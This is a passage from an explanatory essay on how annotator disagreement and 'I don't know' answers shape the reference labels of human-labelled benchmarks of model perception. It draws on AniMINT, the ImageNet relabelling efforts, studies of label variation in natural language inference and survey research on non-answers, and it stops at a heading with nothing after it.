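# Annotator disagreement and "I don't know" answers in human-labelled benchmarks of model perception

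## How a benchmark of model perception gets its labels

A benchmark of model perception tests how closely an AI system's reading of images, video or software interfaces matches people's. Researchers run these tests mainly on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text. The tests require an answer key, but instruments can't answer many questions about what a picture shows or what a moving icon means, so researchers ask people. Their answers differ, some are very short, and some are "I don't know". Researchers then have to decide what goes into the key, and that decision can change a model's score.

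A benchmark generally combines one or more test datasets with a metric, a rule for turning a model's outputs into a measure of success, usually a single number. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, adds to this definition that a community of researchers picks the combination as its shared way of comparing models. An item is one thing to label, such as an image, a clip, or an image with a question. An annotator is a person who labels items, either an expert or a crowd worker who does small paid tasks online. The reference is the human answer, or set of answers, that researchers score a model's output against. Many papers call it the "ground truth", which Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) define as the labels that researchers assume to be correct.

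### From people's answers to a model's score

Most projects follow similar stages. Researchers collect answers from one or more annotators per item. They filter out unusable answers, sometimes discarding all of an annotator's work. They then aggregate the remaining answers into one reference per item, using a rule such as majority vote, which picks the answer that more than half of the annotators gave. If no answer has a majority, researchers may adjudicate, either by discussing the item or by having another person decide. They report an agreement statistic, which measures how closely the annotators' original answers matched. Finally, they run the models and score the outputs.

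In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. Majority voting was the usual way to aggregate annotators' answers. Only three datasets were reported to use probabilistic aggregation, in which a statistical model estimates the most likely label from all the answers. Klie and colleagues recommend labelling in cycles, checking each small batch and then revising the guidelines or retraining the annotators until the quality is good enough to aggregate. The publications they examined rarely mentioned pilot studies, training or such cycles.

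The stages affect one another. Suppose five people look at a blurred photograph of an animal and answer "dog", "dog", "wolf", "I don't know" and "I don't know". The last two are non-answers, meaning explicit statements that the annotator does not know or cannot judge. If the researchers filter them out, "dog" has two votes out of three and becomes the reference. If they keep them, "dog" has two votes out of five, and no answer has a majority. The researchers can then send the photograph for discussion, drop it from the benchmark, or include it with its label distribution, the share of annotators who gave each answer, which here is 40 per cent "dog", 20 per cent "wolf" and 40 per cent "I don't know". A model that replies "I cannot tell" is wrong if the reference is "dog", but it matches one of the two most common human answers if the benchmark uses the label distribution.

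Filtering and voting are useful because annotators make mistakes. Klie and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.8 per cent of the instances in ImageNet, a widely used image-classification dataset, are mislabelled. A model that classified every image correctly would still lose nearly six points. For GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels on text, the estimate is as high as 30 per cent, though it is harder to say what makes an emotion label wrong.

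Estimates like these assume that each item has one correct label, and dataset makers long based their methods on that assumption. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) lists "one truth" as the first of seven myths of human annotation. In one example, annotators had to name the relation between a drug and a disease in a medical sentence. Some chose "cause" and others "side effect", and either reading looked reasonable. Aroyo and Welty treated such disagreement as useful information, because it can point to a vague sentence, an ill-fitting set of labels or a careless worker. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave the phenomenon its current name and separated plausible variation between annotators from errors such as slips of attention. Plank still accepts a single label for questions on which people largely agree, such as "Does this image contain a bird?", but finds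 that it often fails for questions like "Is this comment toxic?". In language research, *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveyed more than 110 works and traced a shift from removing disagreement as noise towards predicting it. Kapania and colleagues, reviewing research from 2020 to 2025, still describe a "consensus trap" in how people annotate data.

### AniMINT

AniMINT, a benchmark from the University of Michigan that appeared in April 2026, keeps some annotator disagreement and removes some. Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built it in *Beyond Screenshots* to test whether VLMs understand animations in user interfaces (UIs), such as a bouncing icon or a shaking box. Earlier studies of how VLMs read interfaces had mostly used static screenshots, which cannot show motion.

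The dataset has 300 clips. The percentages in *AniMINT*, the dataset's public card (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), work out to 225 clips from mobile devices, 47 from the web and 28 from desktop software. The median animation lasts 3.59 seconds. For each one, the researchers recorded when it starts and ends, where it appears on the screen, the user's situation, and any action the user had just taken. Annotators and models are both shown a green box around the animated region.

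Two groups of people labelled the clips. Three interface and user-experience designers, paid 20 dollars an hour, assigned each clip one of seven purposes. They worked from written definitions and three example animations for each purpose.

| Purpose | What the animation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transition | Supports a change of layout | Flames burn away the open tabs of a privacy browser |
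| Demonstration | Shows how the interface or a part of it works | A demo of how to set up Face ID |
| Guidance | Steers the user towards an intended action | An arrow prompts an upward swipe to catch a Pokémon |
| Feedback | Responds visibly to something the user did | A ripple appears when two iPhones come close enough to share files |
| Visualization | Represents system status or data | A bottle icon fills up during loading |
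| Highlight | Draws attention to particular content | A ripple pulses around a menu button |
| Aesthetic | Adds visual appeal or emotional effect | Confetti falls from the top of the screen |

The other, larger group consisted of 300 crowd workers from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for paid online studies. Each worker was paid 3 dollars to watch ten clips, and each clip received ten independent responses, for 3,000 in all. Workers described what moved or changed in their own words rather than choosing from categories. They then imagined themselves as the user and explained the animation's purpose, either the message it conveyed or the action it was meant to prompt. All the workers were in the United States, had English as their primary language, and had completed at least 1,000 tasks on the platform with a 100 per cent approval rate. That record makes carelessness a less obvious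 explanation for an "I don't know" answer, though it doesn't rule it out.

Liang and colleagues removed only empty or inappropriate replies from the crowd's answers. They kept brief replies and explicit non-answers such as "I don't know" because, they argue, these capture ambiguity in the animations themselves, and a robust VLM should show similar uncertainty when an animation confuses people. This reasoning treats a non-answer as evidence about the clip, not only about the person who wrote it, and also holds that models should show uncertainty where people do. A reader can accept the claim about people and still want a model that correctly interprets animations most users don't understand.

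Liang and colleagues took the opposite approach with the purpose labels. They used the majority vote of the three experts, and held a follow-up discussion only for clips on which all three had chosen different labels. If one expert chose Highlight and the other two chose Guidance, the final label did not record the disagreement, and the procedure did not require anyone to ask why that expert had seen the clip differently.

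Liang and colleagues also reported that, before any of this, the experts agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. They call this substantial and reliable. The figure covers only the experts' original purpose labels and does not measure how far the ten crowd workers agreed about what a clip meant.

AniMINT preserves annotator disagreement in its free-text answers but not in its purpose labels. For each clip, the public card lists ten descriptions of the effect, ten of the meaning, and one purpose. Both the free-text answers and the purpose labels are used to score the models. The best model matched the experts' purpose label on 64 per cent of clips, and GPT-5-mini, which was also one of the nine VLMs under test, rated how close each VLM's interpretation came to the crowd's. For their main results, Liang and colleagues had GPT-5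 condense the ten interpretations into a single summary and compared the VLMs with that, so a reply kept in the data may not count in the score.

The experts applied a fixed scheme of categories, and accuracy is easiest to compute when each clip has one right option. The crowd workers reported what they understood. These differences could justify treating the two layers of labels unequally, but only if the experts and crowd workers were answering different questions, and it is not obvious that they were.

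### Fact, intention and interpretation

Suppose a benchmark includes a recording of a password box that shakes from side to side after a wrong entry. A label might record a fact about the item, such as whether the box moved, in which direction, or how many times. An annotator who counts two shakes when the recording has three is wrong, and anyone can prove it by stepping through the frames. A label might instead record what the designer intended, presumably to tell the user that the system had rejected the password. This question also has a right answer, but the recording doesn't contain it, and the designer is the best source. Or the label might record how people interpret the shake. If seven viewers in ten take it as a rejection, two think the system is still checking, and one doesn't know, the correct label is that distribution, including the "I don't know" answer.

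The designer's intention and most people's interpretation are the same for a familiar animation, so they are easy to confuse. But they can differ even for the shake of a login window. Coding Horror's *Comparing GUIs* quotes a comparison of Mac OS X with Windows XP that praised the shake but warned that it might not be enough to tell a novice that the password was wrong. Such a novice, asked what the shake means, could honestly write "I don't know". That reply is an accurate record of one user's interpretation, though it is useless as a statement of the designer's intention.

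A reverse case appeared in February 2026, after Mario Guzmán proposed making an app's window shake when the user clicks its Dock icon, to help the user find a small window on a large screen. The shake was intended to mean "here I am". Unsung's *Hello... I am right here!!!* (2026) welcomed the idea but reported still associating the movement with "wrong password", which it has meant on the NeXT computer and its descendant, macOS, since the late 1980s. Kafasis, whose company had faced the same problem with one of its own apps, agreed in *Here I Am!* (2026) that the shake attracts attention and that it already means something else. A frame-by-frame description could be the same for both windows, but the intention is different, and some viewers will still take the shake to mean "wrong password".

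When a label records a fact, pooling people's answers can estimate that fact, and a measurement can check the estimate. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, describes a livestock competition in which guesses at an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. He contrasts this with emotion labels. If one person reads gratitude in a statement and two others read approval, no measurement can show that the first person was wrong.

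AniMINT contains all three targets. In a preliminary test, Liang and colleagues asked the models to recognise simple effects such as rotation or fading in clips they had made themselves, so they knew the right answers without annotators. The purpose categories are closer to intention. Guidance, for instance, steers the user towards an "intended interaction", and the experts had to infer that intention from clips of existing apps and websites. In one clip, the McDonald's logo bounces into view and the last frame reads "Your order is confirmed". The reference label is Aesthetic, but six of nine models chose Feedback, which Liang and colleagues count as an error caused by the text on the screen. They are probably right if the label stands for what the company wanted from the bounce, but Feedback is a reasonable answer if it stands for what a customer takes from the clip, since the customer learns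 that the order went through.

Interpretation fits most naturally in the free-text layer, but that layer's question asks for both the animation's purpose and the message that the user receives. An annotator who replies "I don't know" may have understood nothing, or may have understood the message but be unsure what the designer intended. Interpretation also depends on the population. Liang and colleagues point out that red in financial software often signals a rise in some Asian countries and a fall in the United States, where all their annotators were. Ten annotators in the United States could agree on what a clip of a stock chart means, and their answers could still be a poor guide to how users in those Asian countries would read it.

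## Why annotators disagree about what they see

Two people can give the same picture different labels for at least five reasons. The simplest is a slip, an answer the annotator would take back on a second look, such as clicking "car" when the photograph plainly shows a bus.

The image may also hold too little evidence. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. One photograph carried the label "Saharan horned viper" but showed a sidewinder, which to a non-expert looks almost identical. The team confirmed this with evidence from outside the image, by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah.

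Annotators who see the same thing can still disagree when a category has a vague boundary. Suppose three annotators watch an air mattress lose about 60 per cent of its air and must say whether it is deflated. If one counts it as deflated once it has lost 50 per cent, another at 70 and the third at 90, they answer "yes", "no" and "no", although all three would give the same estimate of how much air is left.

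An underspecified question leaves annotators to guess what the researcher wants. The ImageNet annotators repeatedly had to decide, for example, whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. Annotators perceive the image correctly in these cases, and either rule would work as long as everyone follows the same one.

Annotators also differ in experience and values. All seven ImageNet annotators had European backgrounds, and Volkov and colleagues name the abaya, a loose robe that some Muslim women wear, as a class outside their cultural experience. Someone who grew up around abayas might distinguish them from similar garments at a glance. Values matter more when the label is a judgement. Two people can notice every detail of a swimwear poster and still disagree about whether it is suitable for a school wall.

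Xu and Jurgens instead group the causes by whether they arise from the data (such as poor quality and ambiguity), the task (such as wording, interface and rating scale) or the annotator (such as personality, group identity and inconsistent behaviour).

| Source of disagreement | Place in the taxonomy of Xu and Jurgens | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Annotator; sometimes task, if fatigue or the interface caused it | A second look |
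| Too little evidence | Data | A better image, or information from outside it |
| Vague boundary | Data and task together | A stated cut-off, or a scale in place of yes or no |
| Underspecified question | Task | A more exact question |
| Experience or values | Annotator | Little, short of changing who answers |

Disagreement over a vague boundary can't be attributed to the data or the task alone. Xu and Jurgens note that the same text can be clear under one formulation of a task and ambiguous under another. Similarly, "Has it lost any air?" is an easy question to answer about the mattress, but "Is it deflated?" is not.

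Annotator factors include both careless mistakes, which a benchmark maker will want to remove, and sincere judgments, which they may want to keep. Xu and Jurgens separate systematic from random variation because they want models to predict disagreement, and a model can only learn the systematic part. But systematic variation can be wrong too, as when an annotator confuses the same two snakes every time. Xu and Jurgens also warn against explaining answers by group membership, since demographic attributes don't consistently account for differences on tasks with little social content.

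### The argument for keeping disagreement

The case for keeping disagreement in a benchmark's reference has three premises:

1. The disagreement recurs when new annotators label the same items.
2. Most of it does not come from error.
3. The benchmark's target is human interpretation.

If all three are true, a reference without the disagreement misstates what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

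The opposing view is that disagreement is mainly noise around a correct answer. This is a serious position for visual tasks, since a photographed snake belongs to one species whatever the annotators think. Volkov and colleagues cite a finding that, for fine-grained categories, one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd labels. Wide disagreement also doesn't show that a question has no single correct answer. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a language task on which crowd workers disagreed because they had trouble imagining a different scenario, although typically only one of the labels was correct. The paper concluded that feeding the disagreement to a model, as other researchers had proposed, would not work for that task. On this view, a benchmark that preserves disagreement rewards models for copying people's mistakes, and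 researchers should instead spend the money on training annotators and writing better guidelines.

Researchers have tried several ways to find out which view is right. Most of the direct tests use text, so their numbers don't apply to images, although the same methods work for both.

### Adding annotators

In natural language inference (NLI), annotators assume one sentence is true and decide whether a second follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, sampled 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets, one of which took the first sentence of each pair from image captions. They showed each pair to 50 people, who moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

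One group of researchers reasoned that if raters were all aiming at one true value and missing it by chance, their ratings would form a single bell curve. For each pair, they set ten ratings aside, fitted two models to the rest, one with a single curve and one that could use several, and checked which better predicted the ten. For most pairs the extra curves made no difference. Where they did, they nearly always improved the prediction, so the same clusters of opinion had appeared in ratings the model had not seen.

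This supports only the premise that *some* disagreement recurs, which is weaker than the argument needs. Other work suggests that small groups of annotators miss much of the disagreement. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reported varied labels even on items labelled unanimously in the original dataset. Small groups can be unanimous by chance. If 20 per cent of people read a clip in a second way, the chance that three annotators all give the more common reading is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. With five annotators it is still 33 per cent. AniMINT had three experts per clip, so even unanimous purpose labels could hide a sizeable minority reading.

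If annotators disagreed only because of random slips, at a rate of, say, 3 per cent, every easy item would show a similar small amount of disagreement. Random slips can't explain why one clip repeatedly splits annotators 60 to 40 and the next 98 to 2, so something about the first clip must be dividing them.

Disagreement that persists as annotators are added could still come from an item that misleads people. If 70 per cent of non-experts mistake a sidewinder for a horned viper, a similar share of the next hundred non-experts will probably make the same mistake. Separate clusters of ratings can also come from simple errors, such as when a group of raters overlooks the word "not" and forms a second peak. Adding annotators can therefore show that a disagreement is stable, but not that both sides are reasonable.

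### Asking annotators to check the answers

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested directly for labelling errors. Four annotators labelled 500 NLI items, choosing one or more labels for each item and explaining each label in one sentence. This produced 1,933 pairs of a label and an explanation. At least a month later, the same annotators reviewed all the pairs, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still thought their own explanation made sense.

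By this measure, 188 of the 500 items (37.6 per cent) contained at least one error. Before the check, items had an average of 1.76 different labels. Removing labels that annotators rejected when checking their own work lowered the average to 1.50. Keeping only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted lowered it to 1.28. Self-checking thus removed about a third of the labels beyond one per item, and peer-checking removed nearly two-thirds. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 with self-checking and to 0.69 with peer-checking.

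These figures support both sides. Error was common, even though the annotators were Master's students in computational linguistics and one of the study's authors. But much of the variation remained after the same annotators checked it. The items came from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the proportions don't describe ordinary data.

Whether a label counts as an error also depends on who judges it. In one item, annotators read that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" apiece and had to decide whether preprints can cost as much as 5 dollars. One annotator called this a contradiction but later rejected their own explanation for that label. Two of the other three accepted it. The label is therefore an error if the annotator who gave it decides, but valid if the peers do. Peer-checking works by vote, so it can reject a reading just because most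 annotators don't share it.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data with a statistical model that divides disagreement among four possible sources: the item, the annotator, the occasion, and the match between two particular people. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error when the consensus label was treated as the truth, but lower odds when each annotator's own later verdict was used instead. Annotators generally stood by their answers to ambiguous items, even where others disagreed. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretations describe this dataset better than a single shared truth.

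Chew and colleagues' figures are more mixed. In their model of who accepted whose explanations, differences between items (a standard deviation of 0.97) were nearly as large as differences between judges (1.08), and the match between particular pairs of people mattered less (0.48). The differences between judges may only mean that some are stricter than others, which is hardly a difference of perspective. With four annotators, none of these estimates can be very firm. They also caution that people may agree with each other because they share a bad shortcut or because they are experts among novices, so the pattern is evidence of valid variation but not proof.

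Annotators' explanations can also reveal disagreement when their labels match. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators gave the same label but understood the text differently in about 13 per cent of cases. In a visual benchmark, two designers might both label a pulsing button "Highlight", one because they think it marks a new feature and the other because they think it warns of an unfinished step.

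### Asking the same person twice

If disagreement comes from stable differences in experience or values, each annotator should give an item the same label when asked again. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 items from each of four language tasks, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Crowd workers labelled the items twice, two weeks apart, and sixteen people completed all of the labelling.

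| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does the expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People disagreed with each other on about 33 per cent of comparisons and with their own earlier answers on about 26 per cent, a gap of only 7.5 percentage points. This is the best evidence for the noise view. If stable personal differences played no part, and everyone drew each answer afresh from the same distribution for that item, two answers from one person would match as often as two from different people.

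Annotators sometimes change their answers because an item is ambiguous, not because they made a mistake. Someone who finds both readings plausible may choose one this week and the other in two weeks' time. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use annotators' consistency over time to identify why they disagree. They reasoned that people who disagree with each other but repeat their own answers have different perspectives, while people who disagree with each other and also change their own answers face an ambiguous item or have done poor work. To check this, two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels showed no significant relation to the measured consistency, and the two researchers barely agreed with each other on some tasks.

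How consistently people judge also depends on what they are judging. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. Agreement on similarity of meaning was low (alpha = 0.329), but annotators were highly consistent with their own earlier ratings when the same pairs came back in reverse order. Two annotators' ratings were within one point of each other in 81.5 per cent of comparisons. These results look more like annotators placing the boundaries of the scale differently than answering at random.

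An annotator who labels the same text differently on different occasions is not necessarily labelling at random. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared an expert's repeated readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The labels followed a similar sequence each time, starting one step earlier or later. The study covered only this one reader.

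### Relabelling ImageNet

For images, the effort to correct ImageNet is the longest-running test of whether disagreement with labels is only noise. If it were, careful relabelling should produce a cleaner set with one label per image.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) used a group of image models to propose labels for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They kept the original label wherever every model agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for people to check. Five raters worked on each task and saw up to eight candidate labels at once. They answered "yes" or "no" if they were 95 per cent sure, and "maybe" otherwise. A statistical method then estimated each rater's error rate and combined the answers.

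Relabelling produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and none for the other 3,163. The original label was among the accepted ones for 90 per cent of the labelled images. About 29 per cent of the relabelled images had several objects or a category with duplicate names, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which are separate ImageNet classes.

Some of the original labels were wrong, partly because of the question annotators were asked. They saw one proposed label and confirmed or rejected it, so they could accept "quill" for a feather boa if "feather boa" wasn't offered as an alternative. Like Beyer's team, *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) changed the question, asking annotators to select all the relevant labels for 10,000 images instead of validating one label for each.

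Single labels also distorted the scores. Most of the images labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that chose at random among the correct labels would match the original label only about 30 per cent of the time. Two leading models of the period reached 71 per cent, so they had evidently learned which of the correct labels the labelling procedure tended to produce. The single labels thus misrepresented what the images show, which is a matter of fact rather than interpretation.

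For the current successor, Volkov and colleagues labelled the whole validation set from scratch. They found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were incorrect, that 33.3 per cent of the images needed several labels, and that 3.8 per cent showed no ImageNet class. Other estimates of the error rate range from the 5.8 per cent mentioned earlier to about 20 per cent in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). The estimates presumably differ partly because the studies define errors differently.

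Annotators disagreed even though they were trained and talked to each other. The team first asked them to label every visible object, including some only a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team then limited the instruction to what a viewer notices immediately and added markers for toys, drawings and reflections. On a set of challenging images where OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with the human labels, the annotators accepted the model's suggestion about half the time, which points to a fair number of slips and oversights in the human labels. Annotators still differed at the end over which objects they noticed, which they called dominant and where they drew the boxes.

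ImageNet had many errors, and better procedures can remove them, as the noise view holds. But much of the apparent disagreement was neither error nor a difference in perspective. "Desk" and "keyboard" are both true of the same photograph, and people only appear to disagree because the format allows one answer. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a similar mixture in models' remaining mistakes on images with several labels. Nearly half were valid alternatives, while human reviewers could readily identify about 40 per cent of the errors of even the best models. When the question causes the disagreement, rewriting it is better than voting on the answer or preserving the split.

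### Disagreement over video

Video adds change over time, which gives annotators more boundaries to draw. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested whether video world models, which generate video of a scene as it develops, continue a process while it is hidden from view. For instance, a mattress with an open valve should go on deflating after the lights go out. Three crowd workers answered five yes-or-no questions about 180 generated videos.

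Pairs of workers agreed on whether the scene stayed coherent in 91.1 per cent of videos, but on whether the process had progressed in only 74.7 per cent, whether the physics was plausible in 72.2 per cent and whether the scene had been properly hidden in 65.9 per cent. When three people choose between two answers and don't all agree, only one of the three possible pairs agrees. If all three workers judged every video, they must have split over progress on about 38 per cent of the videos and over hiding on about half.

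Ma and colleagues examined videos on which their automatic judge, a VLM, disagreed with the workers, and found that the workers had often disagreed with each other too. They describe two causes. Workers may apply different thresholds, such as how much a mattress must deflate to count as fully deflated, or how dark a room must be for the lights to count as off. The salience of a small glitch also varies between people, so one person ignores what another treats as a failure. They conclude that such disagreement comes from the evaluation task rather than from a shortcoming of the annotators.

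That explanation is plausible, especially because people and the automatic judge had trouble with the same videos. But it is the researchers' interpretation of the examples, and they did not report asking the workers for their reasons or showing them the videos again, so mistakes may account for some of the disagreements. Different thresholds are also a weak reason for keeping a disagreement. A researcher who wants to know whether a model understands deflation could avoid the problem by asking how much air the mattress has lost. Differences in what people notice are harder to remove, since they may be part of what a benchmark of perception is meant to measure.

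### When interpretation is the target

The argument for keeping disagreement also assumes that the benchmark's target is human interpretation. That is true of AniMINT's question about the message a user receives, but not of questions of fact, such as the species of a snake or how many times a password box shakes. The argument therefore works for only some of the questions in a benchmark.

Where the premise holds, evidence of inconsistency carries less weight. A real user usually sees an animation once, in whatever mood or state of attention they happen to be in. If the same person would understand it one day but not another, that variation is part of how people receive the design. Accidental clicks are different because they don't reflect an interpretation. Inattention is harder to classify, since a person hurrying through a paid survey may be inattentive in a way that a person using their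 own phone is not.

AniMINT's published procedure can't separate these cases. Liang and colleagues did not report asking any crowd worker to revisit a clip or judge other people's answers. Their claim that brief replies and non-answers capture ambiguity in the animations is reasonable, but the distribution of answers alone can't show what caused them. Showing each worker the ten answers some weeks later, as in VariErr, would test the claim fairly cheaply.

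Xu, Santosh and Plank (2026) argue in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that human label variation is a signal that can make models more robust, and that it also deserves preserving as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German) because it expresses human pluralism. This second reason applies whatever a benchmark is meant to measure. They focus mainly on the preference data that developers use to train language models after the initial training, where datasets routinely reduce several people's judgements to one label and create a consensus that never existed.

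Their argument has an advantage over the signal view. If disagreement is valuable only because it improves models, researchers can discard it once it stops helping, whereas a commitment to pluralism gives them a reason to keep it even then. The argument is most convincing for questions of value, such as whether the swimwear poster is offensive, where a majority label removes some people's considered views from the record.

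The case for preserving disagreement as an end in itself is much weaker for perception. Correcting a miscounted shake doesn't silence anyone, and few people would feel excluded by a rule that a mattress counts as deflated at 80 per cent. Xu, Santosh and Plank also define human label variation as *legitimate* disagreement, so their principle only applies once someone has separated it from error, which the tests above do imperfectly and at some cost. Preserving every answer would preserve the mistakes too, and would still leave out people who were never asked, such as users outside the United States in AniMINT's case. Even if preserving disagreement is an end in itself, a benchmark maker still has to decide how many opinions to collect. With a fixed budget, paying for fifty opinions on each clip instead of ten means covering only a fifth as many clips.

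## What an "I don't know" answer records

Annotators can answer "I don't know" for different reasons, but the dataset records the same answer each time. Suppose five crowd workers watch a clip of a shaking password box and each types "I don't know". One looked away and missed the movement. Another saw the shake but didn't know what it meant. A third couldn't choose between "wrong password" and "still checking". A fourth thought the shake was a display fault, so a question about its message didn't seem to apply. The fifth understood the clip but wanted to finish the survey.

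These "I don't know" answers are evidence of different things. An item is ambiguous if competent, attentive people can read it in more than one way, and only the worker who was torn between two readings reported this directly. The worker who saw the shake but didn't understand it showed that the animation is obscure to at least one person. That would be useful to a designer, but an obscure animation can still have only one meaning. The worker who suspected a fault may have exposed a poorly worded question. The workers who looked away or were in a hurry reveal almost nothing about the clip.

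The pattern of replies can sometimes separate these cases. Each AniMINT worker labelled ten clips. If one worker wrote "I don't know" for nine clips that everyone else explained, the cause is probably the worker. The clip is probably the cause if eight workers got stuck on it but explained all their other clips. Neither pattern shows whether people missed the movement or failed to understand it, so a follow-up question would be needed to find out.

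### Evidence from opinion surveys

Pollsters have the same problem and have studied it for much longer. Coombs and Coombs posed it in the title of a 1976 article, *"Don't Know": Item Ambiguity or Respondent Uncertainty?* *Latent Class Analysis of Survey Questions That Include Don't Know Responses* (1989) presented statistical models that distinguish four reasons for the answer: having no opinion, being torn, holding a view close to the dividing line between the options, and misunderstanding the question. The four reasons do not include unwillingness to make the effort to answer.

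In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) used nine experiments from three household surveys and found that "no opinion" options appealed most to the respondents with the least education. They concluded that offering such an option encourages satisficing, in this case skipping the work of forming an opinion. On their account, the option leaves fewer answers without improving those that remain. Many survey organisations have followed their advice and don't offer it. If they are right, and the same holds for annotation, some of AniMINT's "I don't know" replies came from workers who could have answered.

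Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the advice again online. They recruited 4,810 people through Prolific, the platform that AniMINT used, and asked whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Half the respondents could choose "don't know", and everyone could skip a question. Non-answers made up 15 per cent of responses with the "don't know" option and 0.05 per cent (10 of 19,240) without it. One respondent, who was asked the estate tax question again without the option, wrote to complain that the second answer was forced and therefore invalid.

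People who have no answer, then, rarely say so unprompted. AniMINT's workers typed into free-text boxes, so they could always write "I don't know", but the questions didn't offer it as a choice. The workers also had perfect approval records to protect, which gave them a reason to write something that looked like work. The comparison with a two-option poll is loose, but more workers may well have been confused than admitted it.

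The rate of non-answers also depended heavily on the question. When Elkjær and Wlezien offered the option, 38.5 per cent of respondents chose it for the estate tax and 20 per cent for capital gains tax, compared with roughly 6 to 13 per cent for the other six policies. Offering it raised non-answers by more than 20 percentage points among people who knew little about politics and by about 10 points among those who knew the most.

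People who were offered a "don't know" option but still gave an opinion were surer of it than people who weren't offered one, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien infer that the option removes answers from people who would otherwise guess, and they think satisficing theory gives little reason to expect the difference. But if lazy respondents choose "don't know", those who remain will be more engaged, and probably surer too. Respondents with little political knowledge provide better evidence of guessing. Without the option, they split almost evenly over keeping the estate tax, as they would if they were guessing. With it, only 39 per cent of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. Each theory fits some of the questions, but across all respondents and policies the balance of opinion moved by only about one point, which was not statistically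 significant and is what satisficing theory would predict.

Many annotation questions have a right answer, and for questions of this kind there is clearer evidence that people who answer "don't know" usually don't know. *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* asked people who had chosen "don't know" to guess anyway, and their guesses were no better than chance. Jessee (2015), in *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, also rejected the claim that such replies conceal a good deal of knowledge. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* cites research suggesting that about 3 per cent of people who know a fact still mark "don't know".

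Willingness to say "I don't know" varies between groups. *"Don't Know" Answers in Cross-National Surveys* found, in data from 1964 and 1965, that Norwegians were much more inclined than the French to give a wrong answer rather than admit ignorance. A clip could therefore appear clearer in one country than in another only because annotators in the first are more reluctant to say they don't know.

### AniMINT's reason for keeping non-answers

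Liang and colleagues kept "I don't know" replies, arguing that they capture ambiguity in the animations and that a robust model should be unsure when people are. Two invented clips show a gap in this reasoning.

| What ten workers wrote | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| The app rejected the password | 7 | 4 |
| The app is still checking the password | 0 | 3 |
| I don't know | 3 | 3 |

If "rejected" is the correct meaning of both clips, everyone who offered a meaning for clip A was right. The other three workers didn't recognise a convention that the rest knew, so their replies record ignorance. Clip B does look ambiguous, because the meanings offered were split between "rejected" and "still checking". The non-answer rate can't be used to tell the clips apart, since it is 30 per cent for both.

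Survey research gives Liang and colleagues some support. Graham (2021), in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, analysed 161 questions from 11 surveys. The percentage of people who said "don't know" explained about half the variation in how confident the other respondents were. In one set of questions, about two recent presidents and ten presidential contenders, it explained more than 90 per cent. Graham interprets the pattern with a threshold model, in which people answer only if their certainty passes some level. A difficult question makes most people less certain, so more of them fall below that level, and those still above it tend to be less sure than they would be about an easier question.

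If this carries over to animations, the seven workers who explained clip A were probably less confident than ten workers who all explained another clip. Graham found the relation most reliable between similar questions, and AniMINT uses the same two questions for every clip. Non-answers may therefore help identify which clips people find hard.

A question can be hard without being ambiguous. Many people are unsure about the estate tax because they know little about it, even when the question is clear. Ten answers also give only a rough estimate of difficulty. If 20 per cent of users wouldn't understand a clip, there is about an 11 per cent chance that all ten workers would.

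### When a model should hesitate

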